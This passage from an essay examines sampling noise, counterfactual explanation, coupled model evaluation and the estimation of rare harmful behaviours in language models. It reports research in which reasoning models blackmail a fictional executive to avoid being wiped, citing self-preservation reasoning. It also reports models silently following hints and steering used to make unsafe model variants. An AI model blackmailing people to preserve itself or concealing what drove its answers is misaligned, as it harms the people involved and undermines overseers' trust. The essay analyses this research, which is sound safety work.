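Before the change, both columns contain 40 runs with A, 30 with B and 30 with C. Afterwards, both contain 10 with A, 50 with B and 40 with C. Counting tokens therefore can't distinguish the samplers here either. They differ only in how they pair the outcomes, and no one can observe a pair without controlling the noise. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), Michael Oberst and David Sontag made the general point that data alone can't distinguish two mechanisms that give the same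 probabilities under every intervention.

Oberst and Sontag proposed counterfactual stability as a reason to prefer some mechanisms. Suppose the sampler picked token $i$, and a change then takes the probabilities from $p$ to $p'$. A sampler is counterfactually stable if, with the same noise, it never switches to a token $j$ for which

$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i}\ge\frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

In other words, the outcome changes only if the new token's probability grew by a larger factor than the old one's. Inverse-transform sampling breaks this rule when it moves from B to C, but Gumbel-max never does. The rule allows the 2.1 runs that move from C to B, because B's probability grew by the larger factor.

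This rule seems sensible for explanations, since an outcome shouldn't change without a reason. It also makes some difference in practice. When Chatzi and colleagues repeated their test with inverse-transform sampling, reusing the old noise still kept the text closer to the original than drawing new noise did, but not as close as it had with Gumbel-max.

But Gumbel-max isn't the only mechanism that satisfies counterfactual stability. Guy Lorberbom and colleagues developed a wider family of mechanisms in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021), which Ravfogel and colleagues cite as showing this. Chatzi and colleagues mention a further criticism by Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, who found cases where counterfactual stability permits the kind of switch it was meant to exclude.

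Ravfogel and colleagues also argue for Gumbel-max using a model of human choice that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. In that model, each option has a fixed value plus an independent random amount from the same distribution, and the person chooses the option with the largest total. If there are more than two options and the probabilities follow the softmax, the random amounts must have a Gumbel distribution. This argument doesn't help with samplers that work differently, such as inverse-transform sampling.

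### When we know the sampler

For an actual run, we may not need these arguments, because we can look at the software. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the standard sampler in PyTorch, a widely used library, is a version of Gumbel-max. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) describes a sampler that divides each token's probability by a separate random number drawn from an exponential distribution, then picks the token with the largest result. This is Gumbel-max in another form, because the negative logarithm of an exponential random number has a Gumbel distribution.

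If engineers know the sampler and have recorded its noise, they can check whether this run would have produced B with the other prompt by rerunning the machine with that prompt and the same noise. With inverse-transform sampling and a draw of 0.65, the run would have produced C, even if that looks unreasonable. Counterfactual stability is a standard for choosing a model of an unknown mechanism, so it isn't a reason to reject this result when the mechanism is known.

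Even with a known sampler, it can be hard to compare outputs under "the same noise". If the new prompt leads to an answer with an extra word near the beginning, the tenth random draw no longer goes to the same part of the sentence. We then have to decide whether to keep the noise the same at each position or for each corresponding word, and the second option may have no clear meaning once the two texts diverge. Truncation also complicates the comparison, because a token that top-k sampling had excluded may have had a very large noise value, which had no effect until the change let the token back in.

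Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to the whole approach. Suppose a model says "blue" when asked for its favourite colour, and someone wonders what it would have said if asked for its favourite food. Beckers thinks they can simply ask it. In his view, any answer it gives is one it might have given, and knowing that it said "blue" adds nothing further. In the example with A, B and C, he would say that after the change the model might have produced any of the three, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, whichever token it had produced before.

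He argues that replaying Gumbel noise matches neither of two reasonable ways to describe a model. One is a literal description, which includes the deterministic generator that the machine uses, and the other is an idealised description, which leaves out the generator and treats each token as a random outcome. Using Gumbel noise regardless of the model's sampler just adds a bias towards answers close to the original. People who want to explain an output often look for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different answer, and the bias makes such changes harder to find.

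This seems right about the network by itself, since what a particular run would have produced depends on the sampler as well as the weights. But it doesn't count against replaying the recorded noise on the original software, which is what the literal description calls for. Beckers's answer is the natural one when the noise is unknown or truly a matter of chance, and it leaves Lewis's question unanswered, as Lewis thought it should be.

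Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) raise a different problem in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*. The same token can mean different things in different contexts. In their example, a model playing an adventure game meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. To find out whether it would also have been cautious if it had met a lion in the jungle, we could replay the same noise. But option 2 is now to face the lion, and the noise that favoured "2" in the woods makes this reckless choice more likely.

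Their method infers noise for a description of the action, such as "cautious", instead of for the token. It then works out which description would apply in the new situation and looks for actions that fit. They tested this on 250 short biographies, after altering GPT-2 XL's internal calculations to make it write about women instead of men. The most probable profession changed in 40 percent of cases with token noise and in 4 percent with their method. In a similar test on Reddit comments, where they replaced a word of the prompt, the most probable emotion changed in 32 percent of cases with token noise and in 2 percent with their method.

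Much of this improvement is built in, because the method uses the original profession or emotion to choose the new text. The method also bypasses the sampler, so it doesn't show what the machine would have done. If the machine uses Gumbel-max and someone replays its noise, the noise favours "2" in the jungle too. The example mainly shows that the noise explains why the token was "2" but is a poor explanation of the player's behaviour, because it has nothing to do with caution.

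### Giving two models the same luck

Noise also makes models harder to compare. Suppose an evaluator tests two models without knowing that they are identical copies. Because each is sampled with its own noise, one will get some questions right that the other gets wrong, and it may take many runs to show that neither is better. Corvelo Benz and colleagues propose giving both models the same noise, which they call coupled generation. The copies then give identical answers from the first run. If two models give different answers under the same noise, the difference must come from their weights.

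The saving comes from the variance of the difference in scores. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two models' scores on a question, then

$$\text{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R_1-R_2)=\text{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R_1-R_2)+2\,\text{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R_1,R_2)$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and two models get it right with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. With separate noise, the variance of the difference between their scores is $0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45$. With shared noise and a counterfactually stable sampler, the better model is right whenever the other one is, so they differ in 10 percent of runs and the variance falls to 0.09. The evaluator then needs a fifth as many runs to estimate the difference with the same precision.

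Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and found that shared noise reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75 percent. They expect the largest reductions for very similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it. The method assumes that the models have the same vocabulary, so that each noise value belongs to the same token in both.

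Sharing the noise doesn't change how often each model is right, so the difference in their average scores stays the same. But it changes how often one model beats the other on the same question. In the example, with separate noise, the better model is right while the other is wrong in 28 percent of runs, and the reverse happens in 18 percent. With shared noise, those figures fall to 10 percent and 0. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that rankings of three or more models by such wins can differ between shared and separate noise, even with unlimited samples. They suggest that some models' apparent advantages in existing rankings may come from the randomness. However, people who use two chatbots get separate noise from each, so a ranking with separate noise may better predict which one they'll prefer.

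Evaluators also have to be careful about sharing noise between questions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* describes a test in which Qwen2.5-7B answered a set of multiple-choice questions many times, with a single seed for all the questions in each pass. The proportions of A, B, C and D varied from pass to pass 11.8 times as much as they did after the researchers shuffled each question's answers between passes. With independent noise for every question, the ratio was 1.03. The shared random numbers had pushed the answers to many unrelated questions towards the same letter. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing new noise for each question and using it for every model.

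## Does a behaviour that appears in only some runs have a basis of its own?

Developers usually care more about how often a model refuses a request, deceives a user or gets a calculation wrong than about how often it says "mat". Refusals, deceptions and miscalculations each take many tokens, and a model can word the same refusal in many ways. If a model refuses a request in 30 percent of runs, the network may have a specific basis for refusing, or it may just have many separate dispositions to produce one token after another.

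### From tokens to a behaviour

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of a behaviour is the sum of those products over every output that counts as the behaviour. For a prompt $x$ and a set $B$ of outputs, the chain rule gives

$$P(B\mid x)=\sum_{y\in B}\;\prod_{t}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the output $y$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible answers of 500 tokens, so nobody can add up the sum directly. Researchers estimate it by running the model many times and counting. If the tokens' computed probabilities aren't chances, the sum isn't a chance either, but with well-mixed seeds it still predicts how often the behaviour will appear.

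Researchers also have to decide which outputs belong to $B$. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to score each answer for harm, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts an answer as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 could raise the rate of harmful answers without any change to the model that wrote them.

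The chain rule also works one token at a time. If $p_i$ is the probability that the next token is $i$, and $r_i$ is the probability of the behaviour once $i$ is in the text, then the probability of the behaviour before that token is

$$r=\sum_i p_i\,r_i$$

Suppose a model begins its answer to a certain request with "Sorry" 20 percent of the time and with "Sure" otherwise. It refuses in 90 percent of the answers that begin with "Sorry" and in 5 percent of those that begin with "Sure". Before the first token is sampled, the probability of a refusal is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05$, or 0.22. Afterwards it is either 0.9 or 0.05, because the input now includes that token, though the weights haven't changed. The sampler used one random number to choose "Sorry" and didn't use it again, but that number is usually a cause of the whole refusal.

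*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model working out who the British head of state is. If it writes that the current year is 2021, it will probably name Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, King Charles. Bigelow and colleagues point out that a person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" while telling a story is unlikely to change the story to fit, whereas a language model might. But an early token doesn't always decide the outcome. Many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they can correct a mistake along the way.

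### Three systems with the same rate

Imagine three systems that each send a customer ten messages per run and deceive the customer in about 30 percent of runs.

In the first system, an early choice of plan almost determines whether the model deceives. In 30 percent of runs, the model starts on a plan that leads to deception 95 percent of the time, and in the rest it starts on one that leads to deception 2 percent of the time. The overall rate of deception is $0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.299$.

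The second system has no plan. If the model has been honest so far, each message carries a 3.5 percent risk of deception, so the rate over ten messages is $1 - 0.965^{10}$, or 0.30.

In the third system, 30 percent of the prompts that users enter always lead to deception, and the rest never do. This system might use greedy decoding, and all its dispositions are surefire.

The first system's rate is a property of how the sampling set-up responds to one prompt. The weights and settings determine both how probable the bad plan is and what follows from it, and a developer could change either one separately. If retraining lowered the probability of the bad plan from 0.3 to 0.1, the rate would fall to 0.113, even if the model still carried out the plan as reliably as before.

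In the second system, the rate also depends on how long the task is. The same network would have a rate of 51 percent with twenty messages, so the risk per message describes the model better than the rate per run. Whether that risk has one basis depends on why it recurs. If a single component of the network produces it in every message, a change to that component that halved the risk would lower the rate to 16 percent. If the risk in each message has a separate cause, there are ten bases, and removing one would lower the rate only to 27 percent.

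The third system's rate depends on the users' prompts as much as on the model. With different users, it could be 0 or 100 percent. The model has no disposition to deceive with a probability of 0.3, just as nobody in Jansen's example had a particular probability of tasting rat poison. The surefire dispositions could still share a basis, for instance if the network reacts to a word that appears in every prompt that leads to deception.

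The first and third systems are more alike than they look, because once the bad plan is in the text, it affects later tokens just as part of a prompt would. But the weights determine how often the bad plan appears, while users decide how often the bad prompts do.

Experiments can tell the systems apart. The table assumes that in the first and third systems the deception comes only in the last message.

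| Probability of deception if researchers... | One early fork | Ten equal risks | Decided by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| run the same prompt again | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 or 1 |
| restart an honest run after five messages | 0.95 or 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 or 1 |
| double the number of messages | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0 or 1 |

### Restarting runs partway through

Bigelow and colleagues restarted answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 30 items from each of seven tasks. They generated one greedy answer per item. At each position in that answer, they tried every token with a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten tokens, and had the model finish the text 30 times from each. They weighted the final answers by the tokens' probabilities, as in the one-token version of the chain rule, and looked for positions where the distribution of final answers suddenly changed. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens.

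In one item, the model first had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Runs restarted from early in the text gave the right answer, Robin Tunney, more often than any other. At the 34th token, the greedy answer named Mia Sara instead, and nearly all the runs restarted after that point ended with her. Greedy decoding therefore produced an answer that was not the model's most probable one.

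Sudden changes like this appeared in 63 percent of the items in a task about joining the last letters of four names, in 43 percent of a set of exam questions, and in none of the items in a simple task about coin flips. The team also estimated the probability that a run would finish without sampling any token that greatly changed the distribution of final answers. This probability averaged between 13 and 33 percent, depending on the task. In the examples they plotted, the risk of such a change mostly built up slowly, as in the second system, although a few tokens carried a large risk by themselves.

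Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a newer model than GPT-3.5 that reasons at length, and restarted it at sentences instead of tokens. They chose ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they ran the model 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, and compared the final answers. From the second group, they used only the runs where the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning in its place, because a paraphrase would not show the original sentence's effect.

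Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work changed the final answers most, and sentences that carried out calculations changed them less. When the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer at once, the calculations appeared to matter most. The two results differ because a plan can make a later calculation almost inevitable. The calculation is still a cause of the answer, but successful and unsuccessful runs don't diverge there.

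Restarting is better at finding forks than at finding small, scattered causes. With 100 runs, a measured rate of 30 percent has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Removing one of the ten risks in the second system lowers the rate by less than 3 points, a drop that an experiment of this size would usually miss.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to blackmail. In its scenario, an AI assistant with access to a fictional company's emails learns that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and restarted each run 100 times at every sentence. Models often restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the researchers kept restarting until the idea stayed out of the text.

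Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed the outcomes. The change was between 0.001 and 0.003 in KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, and the blackmail rate started at 30 percent, a divergence of 0.003 would be a shift of three or four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. So the blackmail depended more on a plan in the text than on the motive expressed there. Macar and colleagues accept that a motive inside the network could influence the behaviour without showing up in this kind of test.

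They also found a cause spread over whole runs. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, for example that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, they took a run in which the model gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then copied the first part of its reasoning into a prompt with the question but no hint, and ran the model 100 times from there. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Among other changes, the word "Wait", which these models often use when they begin to reconsider, appeared 30 percent less often when there was a hint.

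No single sentence was decisive in the hinted runs. The biased sentences each pushed the model a little further towards the wrong answer, unlike the honest messages in the second system, which do nothing to bring about the deception that follows. These small shifts all came from the hint in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that they had a common basis in the weights.

In another of their experiments, Qwen3-8B read a CV and decided whether to interview the candidate. The researchers grouped sentences from thousands of runs by meaning, restarted the model at each one, and found that sentences in the same group had similar effects in different runs. For instance, sentences describing the candidate as overqualified tended to lead to a rejection. This is some evidence that the model rejects a candidate for the same few reasons, even though the wording varies between runs.

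Research on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, suggests something closer to the first system. *Let It Flow* (2025), for example, reports that a few "crucial forks", such as the choice of the right tool, typically determine whether a long task succeeds. The paper bases this conclusion on an analysis of failed runs and uses it to choose where to restart the model during training.

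A more recent result is harder to interpret. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a test in which researchers cut off a small reasoning model's answers to exam questions at the 25th or the 200th token and sampled new endings. Performance fell, especially after the later cut, which the paper takes as a sign that the model was already locked into a path. But if the new endings were sampled with the same settings as the original answers, the chain rule implies that average performance should stay the same, because an opening from the model with a newly sampled ending is equivalent to an ordinary run. Some openings lead to better results than others, but this doesn't change the average. Unless the drop was due to chance, the original answers must have differed in some way, perhaps in how the researchers decoded or selected them.

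### Behaviours too rare to wait for

A behaviour with a probability of one in a million may never appear in testing, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce it about a thousand times daily. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate such probabilities in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used greedy decoding and drew random prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of Spanish word pieces. All the randomness was therefore in the prompts, as in the third system.

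The behaviour was outputting one particular token, which happened on between one prompt in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton found the true rates by running three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so simple counting would almost never have found a case.

One kind of method, importance sampling, searches for prompts that produce the token and then corrects the estimate for having searched. Another kind records the list of numbers from which the network computes its logits, for many ordinary prompts. It splits each list into two parts that are uncorrelated across prompts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines the first part from each prompt with the second part from every prompt. With 65,536 prompts, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial lists.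 The estimate is the proportion of these lists that would produce the token, so the method doesn't need to find a prompt that produces it.

Importance sampling was more accurate, but the second method also did better than counting. The network's internal states on ordinary prompts therefore carry information about how often it gives an output that none of those prompts produced. We would expect this if the weights and the distribution of prompts determine the output's probability. So researchers can have evidence about a disposition without seeing it manifest, as an engineer can tell from a glass's structure that it is fragile.

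But such estimates rely on assumptions about the network. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found on the same small models that treating the two parts as independent tends to make the estimates too high, particularly for the rarest tokens. Their method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. If one in ten of the internal states that reach each stage passes it, the estimate after six stages is one in a million. The results were less biased, but the errors varied more from token to token, and the method still has to assume a distribution for the internal states.

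Both papers are about random prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also consider random answers to the same prompt. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. They measured this probability for between 100 and 1,000 queries and used the ten highest values to predict the highest value among up to 90,000 queries.

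For example, suppose the highest probability is 0.0001 among 100 queries and 0.001 among 1,000. Their natural logarithms are −9.2 and −6.9, so a tenfold increase in queries moves the logarithm a quarter of the way to zero. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the logarithm will be −5.2 for 10,000 queries and −3.9 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.006 and 0.02. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

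This regularity does not show that the behaviour has a single basis, because a hundred unrelated weaknesses in the weights could give the same curve as one. Jones and colleagues justify the pattern with extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, which predicts similar patterns for many kinds of distribution, regardless of what produces them. They also found that the behaviour can be likely to appear at least once across many queries even when no single query is likely to produce it. If each of a thousand queries has a 0.001 probability of producing it, the probability that at least one does is 63 percent, by the same arithmetic as in the second system.

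Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of rare answers to one fixed prompt. Of these measurements, theirs is the closest to measuring a single probabilistic disposition. They first make an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's internal state as it runs. They get this list by comparing the network's average internal state on safe and unsafe examples. They then sample answers from the steered model and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model.

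If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.02 in the steered one, it will appear about 10 times in 500 steered runs. Each occurrence counts as $0.0001/0.02$, or 0.005, of an answer, so the estimate is $10 \times 0.005/500$, or 0.0001, which is the original probability. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the runs. Some other methods need many more answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a method by Dorman and colleagues that repeatedly cuts an answer at a random point and generates a new ending. It needed 128,000 answers for one estimate.

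### What a single rate leaves open

Angell and colleagues also gave five models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get round the models' safety training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

That 74 percent is compatible with very different probabilities of a harmful answer in a single run. If every request had the same probability, it would be about one in 7,400. But the figure would also be 74 percent if about three quarters of the requests led to harm in half of their runs and the others never did. The team's separate estimates for each request show that many of the probabilities were low but above zero. The team also found that a harmless rewording of a request could change its probability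 by several orders of magnitude, so each estimate applies only to one exact wording.

With so many runs, even rare errors by the judge also matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would leave 63 percent of the requests with at least one answer flagged as harmful. Its error rate was probably lower than that, since when it judged another model, Olmo-3-7B, it flagged answers to only 17.9 percent of the requests.

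Knowing the exact probability that each request gets a harmful answer wouldn't show how those answers come about. They might all diverge from the harmless answers at the same early point, or at different points in different runs. One component of the network might be responsible for harmful answers about both fraud and weapons, or the two might have unrelated causes. To find out, researchers have to restart runs partway through and change the network.

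### Is the behaviour only a summary?

One could doubt that such a behaviour has a basis of its own, because its probability follows by arithmetic once the set-up has fixed the probability of every token after every possible text. A propensity to refuse would then only summarise many propensities to produce tokens.

Some behaviours surely have a causal basis but not one of their own. One example is producing an output whose fiftieth word begins with a vowel. The chain rule gives this behaviour a probability, and the weights and settings are sufficient for that probability, which is all the 1982 definition requires. But presumably no part of the network is specifically responsible for making the fiftieth word begin with a vowel. The same is true of refusing if no part of the network is specifically responsible for it.

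Although a behaviour's probability is a sum over many possible wordings, most of those wordings can still share a cause. A model may be able to refuse in a thousand wordings, but a single intervention can shift the whole behaviour. If each wording depended on different weights, a developer who wanted fewer refusals would have to suppress each one separately. Angell and colleagues used one steered version of each model for all 313 requests, and it made harmful answers more probable across many subjects and wordings. Steering adds the same numbers at every token, which is equivalent to giving the network some extra fixed weights, so it changes the network, not the prompt.

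The change also does not have to come at one particular token. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that steering a random fraction of the tokens has most of the effect of steering all of them, both for making text less toxic and for making it express an emotion. This would be surprising if the behaviour were a collection of unrelated token choices.

The blackmail experiments give weaker support. Macar and colleagues replaced sentences in the models' reasoning with ones that, for example, expressed doubt or considered alternatives. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on average, but sentences that the model itself had generated at that point in the text reduced blackmail by as much as 100 percent. This shows that a whole behaviour can depend on one step of the reasoning. But replacing a sentence changes only the input for the later tokens, not the weights.

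Steering can change a behaviour through a component that doesn't normally control it, so successful steering doesn't prove that researchers have found the behaviour's ordinary basis. To rule this out, they need to identify a component that is active in ordinary runs and show that disabling it changes how often the behaviour occurs. Stolfo and colleagues did something similar for the entropy neurons, but those neurons affect the spread of a single token's probabilities, which is much simpler than refusing or deceiving.
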